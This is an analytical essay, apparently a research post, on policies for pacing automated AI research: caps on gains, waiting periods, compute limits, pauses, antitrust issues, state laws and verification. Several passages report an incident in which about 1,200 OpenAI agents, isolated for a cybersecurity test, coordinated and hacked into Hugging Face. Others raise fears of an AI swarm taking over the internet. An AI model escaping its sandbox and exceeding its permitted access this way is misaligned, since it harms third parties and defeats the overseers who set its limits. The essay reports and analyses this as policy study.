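Which policy is safer depends heavily on what would happen without a deal. Davidson gives two extreme cases. If an explosion is coming anyway and is 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times as fast can hardly make things worse. If a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction is 10%, Plan A could create a new danger by supplying the missing chips.

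A simple calculation shows how the chance of failure comes in. Let d be the risk of catastrophe with no deal, h the risk if Plan A holds, and f the risk if it fails, meaning that the deal breaks down and nobody destroys the chips. If the chance of failure is b, Plan A is safer than no deal when

(1 − b)h + bf < d.

The table uses invented risks. It assumes a 5% risk if Plan A holds and 8% if a chip freeze holds, with the freeze being riskier because alignment is harder with fewer chips. It also assumes that a failed freeze leaves the world with the same risk as no deal, and that both policies are equally likely to fail.

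| Risk with no deal | Risk after Plan A fails | Plan A is safer than no deal if its chance of failure is below | Plan A is safer than a freeze if the chance of failure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 94% | 38% |
| 50% | 75% | 64% | 11% |
| 10% | 50% | 11% | 7% |

Kokotajlo, who helped write the plan, thinks that loss of control is more likely than not in the current race, which puts him in the top two rows. Someone that pessimistic should prefer Plan A to no deal even if the plan will probably fail. Plan A is much harder to justify over a freeze, because a freeze avoids most of the same danger without making a failure worse. The comparison also depends on how much safer readable AI is. If a successful freeze carried a 20% risk instead of 8%, the threshold in the middle row would rise from 11% to 38%.

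An 11% chance of failure over ten years is a little over 1% a year, and a 38% chance is nearly 5% a year. As precedents, Alexander mentions the US-Russian nuclear arms treaties START and New START, which together lasted for decades, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely survived two years. If the safeguard worked half the time, with countries carrying out the threat after half of all breakdowns, the risk of breakdown at which Plan A becomes the more dangerous choice would roughly double.

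## Rules and agreements that would limit the pace of automated AI research

Companies and governments could slow automated research with much simpler rules than the deal in *AI 2040*. Most proposals made in 2026 limit a single thing, such as how quickly models may improve or how many chips may be used for research. The limits companies have adopted so far are short and voluntary.

### What Chan and colleagues propose

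Chan and colleagues published a broad set of proposals in September 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic are co-authors, so the proposals have some support inside the companies they would restrict. Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare before an explosion starts, because progress during one would outpace normal policymaking.

Governments would need to know what is happening inside the companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report standard figures to governments and outside auditors, including how much of the research AI does and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. Auditors could also test new systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company permanently, as US nuclear inspectors do at power plants.

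Governments could slow research by setting conditions for continuing it. A company might have to show that it monitors its automated researchers well, or keep its capability gains within a limit for each period. Chan and colleagues also want governments to oversee the data centres that do automated research and to prepare ways of pausing particular research jobs.

They warn that governments could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one. The danger is probably greatest when officials must judge whether a system is safe enough, because outsiders can't easily tell a cautious decision from a biased one. A limit set as a number of chips or days leaves less room for favouritism, though a government could still grant exemptions.

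### What Anthropic and OpenAI have said

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. It expected to join a slowdown or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. A credible pause would need companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

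Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He argued this partly because AI progress had sped up drastically since the summer, and partly because about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation, had coordinated and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei fears that a similar swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risks.

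Both companies published new proposals on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but outlines a law with speed limits. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

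In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman also want companies to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

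Anthropic and OpenAI differ on fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. Amodei says it would be dangerous for any company to do this soon. OpenAI's two principles restrict how capable AI becomes but not how much of the research it may do, and the company still aims to build an automated researcher. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, sums up the difference by saying that Anthropic is concerned with how fast AI advances and OpenAI with how much smarter than people it gets. Anthropic's approach would therefore mostly spread progress out, while OpenAI's would cap AI's capabilities at a level that rises over time.

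### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | What it acts on | What someone has to measure | What can build up until it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on capability gains per month | The rate of progress itself | Capability, often and precisely | Improvements found but not yet used |
| Pauses at set capability levels | Time spent at each level | Whether a system has reached the level and whether its safeguards work | Chips, and ideas if research continues |
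| Waiting period before a new model does research | Generation time | When each internal model is finished and what it does | Finished models that are not yet doing research |
| Limit on compute for automated research | Compute, C | What large groups of chips are doing | Chips in other uses |
| Required human involvement | Generation time and the tasks left to people | How carefully people check the work | Work waiting for approval |
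| Compute reserved for safety | The compute left for capability research | The purpose of each project | The reserved chips |
| Limit on the gap between internal and released models | How far rivals and the public lag behind | The abilities and dates of internal models | Little, if the company really releases them |
| Full halt | All research on more capable AI | Whether anyone is still doing it | Chips, unless the halt covers them too |

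### Caps on gains and pauses at thresholds

A monthly cap on capability gains is the most direct way to lower the peak, but nobody can yet measure progress precisely enough to enforce one. By dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's models now gain about 2.4 points a month on the company's capability index. A cap that restored the pace before October 2025 would be about 1.3 points a month. METR couldn't estimate the speed-up precisely even with a year of scores, and an inspector could learn very little from a single month's. A limit on yearly gains, or on the gain between model generations, would be more practical.

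OpenAI's post refers to perplexity as a measure of progress. It shows how badly a language model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight on average (the geometric mean), its perplexity is 8, and a better model scores lower. Over N tokens, with p_i the probability given to the correct token at position i,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i)

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and companies could publish it for every model. But it mostly reflects the main phase of training. A company could make a model much better at research through reinforcement learning or better tools without lowering its perplexity. A company could also lower a model's perplexity by training it on the test text, unless an auditor kept that text secret.

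A company under a cap can keep looking for improvements it isn't allowed to use. If it finds four years' worth of progress in a year and may use only two, it still has two years' worth in reserve. To prevent this, the cap would need to cover research as well as finished models.

Pauses at set capability levels require less frequent measurement. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson proposed that companies stop at either of two warning signs unless they had taken protective measures. The first is software progress in under 18 months that would have taken three years at the pace of 2020 to 2023. The second is AI that can do a wide range of difficult research tasks on its own. The protective measures include an outside body's approval for the most important decisions and security that can withstand a hostile state.

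Anthropic may already have passed the point at which Davidson would have had it stop. METR's central estimate implies that software is improving about three times as fast as it did in 2024 and 2025. At that pace, a company makes three years of software progress in 12 months. At the low end of METR's range, Anthropic has not yet reached Davidson's stopping point.

Threshold rules encourage companies to make their systems look weaker, for instance by testing them without the best tools. They also require someone to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and internal use through a well-defined process. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports that power but thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable because no one can assess the risks well. He would rather slow research by limiting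 its compute.

### Waiting periods

Amodei proposes that a model significantly more capable than its predecessors should not work on improving future models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

Two estimates, both based on AI Futures Project models, suggest that a waiting period would have a modest effect. Lifland finds that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. The delays are short because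 research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait from the 60-day estimate, delaying superintelligence by a year would require a wait of nearly six months.

These figures are delays and do not show how much the peak would fall, but Burtsev's limit on acceleration gives a rough idea. If a wait of W days is the only delay in the feedback loop and r stays constant, the pace of progress takes at least W × ln 2 / ln r days to double.

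| Waiting period | Shortest doubling time of the pace, r = 1.2 | Shortest doubling time of the pace, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 53 days | 14 days |
| 60 days | 228 days | 60 days |
| 90 days | 342 days | 90 days |

Reece thinks even a 14-day wait would effectively limit the recursive part of self-improvement. It would give people time to study a new model, but if r is 2, the pace could still double every two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would restrict an explosion much more, especially if r is only slightly above 1.

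A company could get around the rule by making many small upgrades, none of them "significantly" better than the last. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait covers every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous. The stock of improvements that builds up is limited to what the company can achieve during the wait, but this amount grows with the pace of progress. A model 60 days ahead is four months of progress better if the pace is 2 years of progress per year, and about 20 months better if the pace is 10.

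Delaying training while research continues has much less effect than slowing the research. In Lifland's model, a six-week delay like Anthropic's pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

### Limits on compute and compute for safety

A limit on compute for automated research slows progress by reducing the C^λ term in the growth equation. With λ at 0.7, allowing a company to use only a fifth of its chips for research would cut its pace to about a third. The rule would be hard to enforce because the same chips can switch between serving customers and running experiments within a day. A company could also disguise research as customer work or rent chips abroad. When the limit ended, the other four-fifths of the chips could return to research almost at once, roughly tripling the pace of progress.

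Reserving compute for safety research also leaves less for capability research, but it affects the peak less. Suppose a company raises the share of its research chips that work on safety from 5% to 50%. By the same equation, capability research slows by 36%, while safety research becomes five times as fast. The main benefit is that safety research falls less far behind. Chan and colleagues suggest supporting such work with compute allocations, tax incentives and prizes if companies would otherwise neglect it.

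Deciding what counts as safety research is difficult. Better methods for checking an AI system's answers can make it safer, but they also provide a training signal that makes it more capable. An auditor would have to look at how the company used the results as well as the project's name.

### Human involvement and internal models

Human approval already limits the pace at Anthropic. The company reports that human code review became a bottleneck once AI was writing most of the code, and that its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. If a rule kept people in charge of approving code and choosing which ideas to pursue, and the rule then ended, the backlog of unpursued ideas would be available immediately.

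The easiest way to evade a rule requiring human judgment is to approve work without understanding it. If engineers merge eight times as much code but spend the same total time reviewing it, they spend an eighth as long on each line on average. An auditor could check for this by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic uses an AI reviewer on its proposed code changes, and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Such tools are useful, but the rule would have to specify which decisions AI may not make.

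In June 2026, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested another rule (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company with the best model would not use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then "by definition" stop advancing, but a rival could use the model to build a better one. The rule would then apply to the rival, but the frontier would already have advanced. The rule could still narrow the gap between companies, which was part of Howard's aim. He doesn't want to slow self-improvement and offered the rule as a test for companies that say they want to.

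A simpler version would require companies to release internal models within a set time. This would help outsiders notice an acceleration, but it might raise the peak rate by giving more companies access to models that are good at AI research. Releasing a model quickly also leaves less time to prevent its misuse, and a company could technically comply by releasing a weakened version.

### A full halt

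In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, called for companies to stop improving algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if there is no slowdown. Without a pause, he argues, China could steal the technology in the middle of an explosion, and American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that he sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

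Christiano's pause covers algorithms but not chips, so chips could keep accumulating. If λ is 0.7 and a company's compute grows 2.2-fold a year, as OpenAI's has, a six-month pause makes later progress about a third faster at each level of software. A two-year pause makes it three times as fast. The speedup from a short pause to fix security therefore seems a small drawback next to the danger of theft, but a long pause would need a limit on chips as well.

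In one respect, inspectors could check a complete halt more easily than a partial limit, because any large research run would break the rules. But small experiments and new ideas would be almost impossible to detect.

### Why one company can do little alone

The world's peak rate depends on the fastest company. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and halves its pace while its nearest rival keeps going at full speed. The rival catches up after six months, and from then on the frontier moves at the rival's pace. The slowdown has delayed the frontier by three months without lowering the peak that follows.

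Companies also can't see how fast their rivals' software is improving. Davidson pointed out in 2023 that companies could roughly follow each other's purchases of compute, but a sudden gain in software might stay secret. Fear of such a gain by a rival could make a careful company speed up. Anthropic expects that a pause by one company would change who is ahead but achieve little else.

Amodei thinks companies can spread good safety practices by example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Embedded evaluators could plausibly spread this way, since they slow a company down only slightly. This would work less well for a slowdown, because a rival gains more by refusing to copy it. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier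 Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's efforts to stay in the lead also push others to race.

Employees may be another source of pressure. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reported that the July open letter had 1,095 signatures from employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff. But according to Fortune, the letter didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

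The same problem exists between countries. Amodei supports coordination with China while keeping export controls on chips. Lifland thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic rule alone cannot be enough. He recommends pausing research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If talks failed, under his proposal, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

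### The antitrust dispute

Companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking competition law. US antitrust law generally allows a company to copy a rival's decision independently but forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about the law discourages companies from working together on safety, and that a coordinated pause is the hardest case. It notes that Anthropic has publicly offered to halt its most profitable work if its competitors verifiably do the same.

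Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown. The Associated Press reported these events in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

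Altman's point is sound for anything a company can do alone, including security work, publishing measurements and adopting a waiting period. Amodei's concern applies to a joint limit on the rate of progress, which he describes in his September essay as legally challenging without government support. A waiver would reduce the legal risk, but companies could also use it to protect themselves from competition, so it would need to be limited to specific measures. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on a limit among themselves.

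The federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on September 29 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

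### What state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most advanced AI, but their main requirements do not limit the pace of research.

| State | Main requirements | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
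| Illinois (SB 315) | Similar rules, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

New York's law applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The heaviest users of AI agents at OpenAI could each spend that much in about six weeks. The details of the Illinois audits come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

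Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules, including California's and New York's, either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't say which figures to report. An acceleration could therefore be well under way before the law required anyone to disclose it. The laws could still become useful for pacing. In 2023, Davidson suggested that companies state in their safety policies how fast they can safely go, and a published framework would be a natural place for such a limit. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states may exceed in most areas.

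### Checking compliance

Anthropic considers limits on AI harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses general-purpose equipment. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as an example of successful verification, but notes that such verification systems took decades to build.

Inspectors can check the chips, the work they do and the people who use them. Once they have located the chips, they could require companies to keep records of every job, then choose some at random and run them again to see whether the results match. If 1% of jobs were forbidden, checking 300 of them would find at least one with a probability of

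1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This holds even if there are billions of jobs, so the method takes little work. But it depends on complete records and on inspectors being able to recognise a forbidden job. Sampling also cannot detect chips that a company has hidden.

Evaluators inside the company could fill some of these gaps. Amodei wants them to have access much like an employee's, as some bank supervisors have, and considers this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. They could find out whether staff were really reviewing a new model's work, and when the model began doing research, which is needed to enforce a waiting period. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. The arrangement is much harder between rival countries, because an inspector who can see the research can also pass its secrets to their own government.

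Waiting periods and limits on total compute are probably the easiest rules to verify, because they concern dates and equipment. Verifying a rule about capability requires reliable tests, and verifying a ban on new algorithms requires knowing what researchers have thought of. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop verification tools now, before they have an agreement to verify.

### Deterrence between states

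A state might also slow a rival's research by threatening to sabotage or attack it. *AI 2040* builds this threat into a treaty by making data centres easy to destroy, but countries could make such threats without an agreement. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive military lead could push rivals towards pre-emptive action. They want states to decide whether and how they would deter each other from scaling up automated research, and say that clear rules would help avoid unexpected escalation.

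Deterrence can lower the peak only if the threatened state knows which actions would provoke an attack and believes its rival could detect them. The rival can see a large new data centre but not a better algorithm, so it might attack a harmless data centre or miss an intelligence explosion on chips installed years earlier. The threat of attack could also encourage a state to hide its research or finish quickly before anyone noticed.

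Chan and colleagues suggest war games, shared incident reports and agreed early-warning signs to reduce these dangers. The White House has taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline would let each government ask about a suspicious event before reacting, but it would not let either check how fast the other's research was going.

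## What a slower peak would gain and cost

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that a high peak rate is worrying because people and their institutions would mostly keep their old pace. If everything sped up by the same factor, the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner, and a high peak rate would do little harm. A slower peak would help people and institutions keep up, but it would also delay whatever good AI would do.

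### Which harms depend on the rate

Some dangers depend on how far AI progresses, and a slower peak only postpones them. This would be true if AI eventually let a small group design a deadly virus. Other harms add up for as long as the world stays as it is. People die of diseases that better AI could cure, and each year brings another chance of war or a pandemic. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* distinguishes dangers that add up in this way from "transition risk", Ord's term for the one-off danger of moving to a new technology. A slower peak can reduce the part of the transition risk that comes from speed, but it lengthens exposure to the dangers that add up.

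The rate matters whenever people need a fixed amount of time to do something, such as test a system, copy a rival's method or pass a law. What counts is how much progress AI makes in the meantime. If the task takes time L and v is the rate, this is

G = ∫ₜ₋ₗᵗ v(s) ds

or simply v × L when the rate is steady. The table applies this to the invented rise from the first section, which packs 12 years of progress into one year and peaks at 24. It gives the most progress that AI could make during the task, ignoring progress before and after the rise.

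| Time the task takes | Rise lasts 1 year | Rise lasts 2 years | Rise lasts 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 years | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| 4 months | 7 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 1 year | 12 years | 9 years | 6 years |
| 2 years | 12 years | 12 years | 9 years |

Spreading the rise over two years halves the progress that AI makes during a one-month safety test. It doesn't help a legislature that needs two years to pass a law, because the whole rise could still happen before the law took effect. Lowering a short peak mainly helps people who can already respond within weeks or months, and slower institutions need a much longer rise or a head start.

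### Institutions and safety research that fall behind

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Second World War lasts about seven months and the Cuban Missile Crisis 31 hours, with President Kennedy having 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". In another version, technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

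Technology in general might speed up much less than AI software does. Chan and colleagues point out that even AI far better than people at most things would have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators. A software peak lasting a few months could therefore be over before most of the resulting inventions reached anyone. The thought experiment fits best in areas like hacking, where software alone can change the situation.

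Chan and colleagues contrast hacking with biology. AI can speed up both attack and defence in computer security, because finding a flaw and writing the repair are both digital work. It can also speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Faster progress therefore favours the attacker in biology. Defence can also lag in computer security, because organisations can be slow to install existing repairs.

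Rules can also cause delays. The US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this may have been because the regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. At ten times the recent pace, AI would make five months of progress during that notice period.

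Safety research could fall behind in a similar way. Suppose automation makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research five times as fast. The amount of AI progress that used to take a year would then come with half as much safety research as before. Slowing both by the same factor wouldn't change that ratio, but it would give people more time for work they have to do at their own speed, such as deciding whether to believe what AI systems report about each other. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem. They also expect that as people do less of the research themselves, they will lose the expertise needed to spot problems.

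### Fewer chances to learn from each system

People learn to handle AI partly by noticing failures, investigating them and fixing their causes, preferably before a much more capable system arrives. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, the company disclosed the incident in July 2026, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation in August. At a rate of 10, ten months of progress would happen during each month of such an investigation, and its findings might describe a kind of system that nobody used any more.

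In *Should we pace AI self improvement*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, say that automated research might produce jumps as large as the one to Anthropic's Claude Mythos every week or even every day. The release of Mythos shocked governments and companies because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models.

A slower rate of progress doesn't guarantee smaller jumps between systems. If a company halves its pace and also releases new systems half as often, people have twice as long to study each system but don't see any additional intermediate ones.

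### How a fixed lag becomes a wider gap

Chan and colleagues cite a finding that models anyone can download trail the best closed models by about four months. At the recent pace of progress, a four-month lead means about twice the effective compute. At ten times that pace, the same lead would equal about 3.3 years of progress, or more than 2,000 times the effective compute. In Forethought's simulation, progress has roughly a 20% chance of averaging ten times the recent pace over a year. In the more likely case of three years of progress in one year, the lead would average about one year of progress.

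The public also lags behind the companies. Fist and Khan say companies seem to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. With a two-month wait and a rate of 10, a company's staff would have AI 20 months ahead of what its customers could use. Fist and Khan worry about what a single company might do with such an advantage in hacking or persuasion. Davidson and colleagues think a large enough software explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company. Explosions that also depend on making better chips would probably involve more countries, so a software explosion slow enough for new chips to contribute might spread power more widely.

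Slowing everyone down doesn't necessarily narrow these gaps. If a rule halves the pace of the leader and its rivals from the same date, a rival that was four months behind falls eight months behind, and the gap in progress at each stage stays the same. That gap shrinks if the lag stays fixed in calendar time, for instance because the rival copies published methods or because the company always waits two months before a release.

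A lag can also be useful. Fist and Khan mention a US programme that gives the government access to new models 30 days early, so that defenders can find and fix software flaws before attackers get the same models. At a rate of 10, the defenders' AI would be ten months ahead of the attackers', but the defenders would still have only 30 days to install the fixes.

### Whether AI could speed up adaptation too

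AI could do part of the work of adapting. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI helped people find common ground in democratic debate. More speculatively, they mention brain-computer interfaces that let people think and coordinate faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to make good forecasts, advise on policy and arrange deals that people would otherwise miss.

How much this helps depends on the part of the work that AI can't speed up. If a share h of a process has to go at the old pace and AI does the rest s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

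1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a new safeguard would normally take 12 months to put in place, and AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast. The safeguard then takes 3.4 months. If AI progress is also ten times as fast, AI advances by 2.8 years' worth of progress at the old rate in that time, compared with one year if neither had sped up. Even if AI did its share instantly, the safeguard could keep pace with a tenfold acceleration only if at most a tenth of the work still had to be done at the old speed. So small a share is plausible for repairing software but much less so for vaccinating a population or negotiating a treaty.

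People can reduce h in advance. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best AI models. Changing the rules that restrict their access would give officials some of the benefit of a slower peak without delaying anything. But an official who doesn't trust AI advice, or who accepts only the advice that feels right, would still be slow to act on it.

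### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, so each day of delay might cost nearly that many lives. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Building it immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

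(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or x below about 97%.

This compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so it says little about spreading a rise over an extra year. For that, let p be the chance of catastrophe without the delay, Δ the amount by which the delay lowers it, and m the share of people who die during the delay. If we ignore the value of the extra year itself, waiting improves the odds for people now alive when

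(1 − m)(1 − p + Δ) > 1 − p

which is roughly Δ > m(1 − p). Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of one in 40 a year. With p at 20%, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, so for a short delay the true threshold is nearer 0.6 points.

The delay can also be much shorter than a year. In the invented rise, capping the rate at 12 halves the peak and adds only three months, because progress would have exceeded that rate in only one quarter. Stretching the whole rise to get the same peak would add a year. With p still at 20%, a three-month delay would be worthwhile for people now alive if it lowered the risk by about 0.15 percentage points. A lower cap of 6 would add 13 months.

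Bostrom counts only people who already exist. If future generations matter too, human extinction is a far greater loss, and he notes that even very long delays can then be worthwhile. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom recommends speed in many scenarios, but he also often recommends a short pause near the end, and he warns against drawing policy directly from his models.

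Delay would harm some people more than others. Bostrom notes that the old and the seriously ill have the most to lose from waiting, while healthy young people have more time to wait for safer AI. The poor also have more to gain from an early success, because their lives could improve more and they tend to die sooner.

Delay also prolongs exposure to other dangers. If there is a 1% yearly chance of a global catastrophe that better AI would prevent, stretching the rise from one year to two adds about one percentage point of risk, which is more than the 0.6-point threshold for deaths from ordinary causes. The middle of the rise might be especially dangerous to prolong. Bostrom fears that systems just short of AGI could make weapons easier to build before AI is good enough to protect people from them. However, if each new capability is dangerous mostly when it first appears, spreading out the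 same capabilities adds little risk and gives defenders longer to prepare for each one.

If the leader slows down alone, rivals get time to catch up, and more groups come close to building dangerous AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse would like a responsible leader to have a large lead so that it can slow down during the fastest period. Fist and Khan also want the United States to extend its lead, but one reader objected that this seems to require the acceleration they hope to control. A leader far enough ahead to slow down safely could also abuse its lead.

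The economic cost depends on what companies do with the people and chips they take off automated research. Fist and Khan suggest using them to bring existing AI into more of the economy and to build specialised scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Existing AI is probably far from fully used, so this work could make up for some of the lost benefits, but it couldn't replace cures that only much more capable AI would discover.

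### Whether people would use the time well

Extra months reduce risk only if people use them well. Fist and Khan would therefore pair any slowdown with a shift of resources towards defence, better control of AI systems and wider use of them. They expect that without this preparation, public pressure will produce badly designed laws once the dangers become obvious. Their example is a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow research but also block new computing power for every other purpose.

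Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Companies might spend the time on paperwork that does nothing for safety. Research might move to secret military projects or less careful countries. If a pause came too early and people thought it pointless, they might refuse to accept another when it mattered. A pause could also damage the economy and make people more willing to fight over what they have. Most of these risks apply more to a long halt than to a lower peak, and Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are.

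A gradual rise might also make people respond later. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance is modest, there may never be a moment when most people agree that something serious is happening. They suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. A fast rise would be harder to overlook, but it might leave little time to carry out a response once people agreed on one.

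### When a month is worth most

An extra month before full automation is most useful for work that takes years. MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples include negotiating treaties, building institutions and deciding who will be in office when superintelligence arrives. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two countries might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but a country that had already won would have no reason to share. AI researchers can also influence companies by refusing to work for them, but they will lose most of that influence once AI does the research.

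But one month adds little at this stage. On METR's central estimate of Anthropic's pace, a year's worth of progress takes six months, so an extra month gives people only a sixth more time. At a rate of 10, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks, so an extra month nearly doubles the time. That month could also provide the work of millions of AI researchers, if the company assigned them to safety and could trust the results. Safety research may fall furthest behind during this period, because before it people still limit how fast any field can move, and after it AI may be good enough to speed up safety research as much as everything else.

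Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is just after AGI-level systems exist and before their developers deploy them fully, because researchers could then study the actual system and get help from it. He assumes very rapid safety progress for weeks to months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In his models, the best pause often lasts from a few months to a few years, and it can be worth hurrying through the earlier stages to get there. Hurrying would be a mistake, though, if safety researchers learned little from having the finished system.

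MacAskill and Moorhouse worry instead that some opportunities will disappear before very capable AI can help. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize power and then control the better systems that follow. Testing a finished system wouldn't prevent that. But one of their ideas for lowering the peak, starting the explosion earlier, would leave less time to establish the treaties and institutions they want in place beforehand.

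Chan and colleagues also argue for preparing early, which is consistent with the view that a month is worth most near full automation. Governments and companies can use that month only if they have already built the tools to slow research down and decided what to do with the time.

The disagreement is partly about who could pause at the crucial moment. Bostrom's models have a single decision-maker who is free to wait, whereas a company in a close race might have only weeks before a rival caught up. His pause also works only if a system can do little harm before deployment, which the Hugging Face incident makes doubtful. The pause would have to cover research inside the company, as would a minimum interval between generations.
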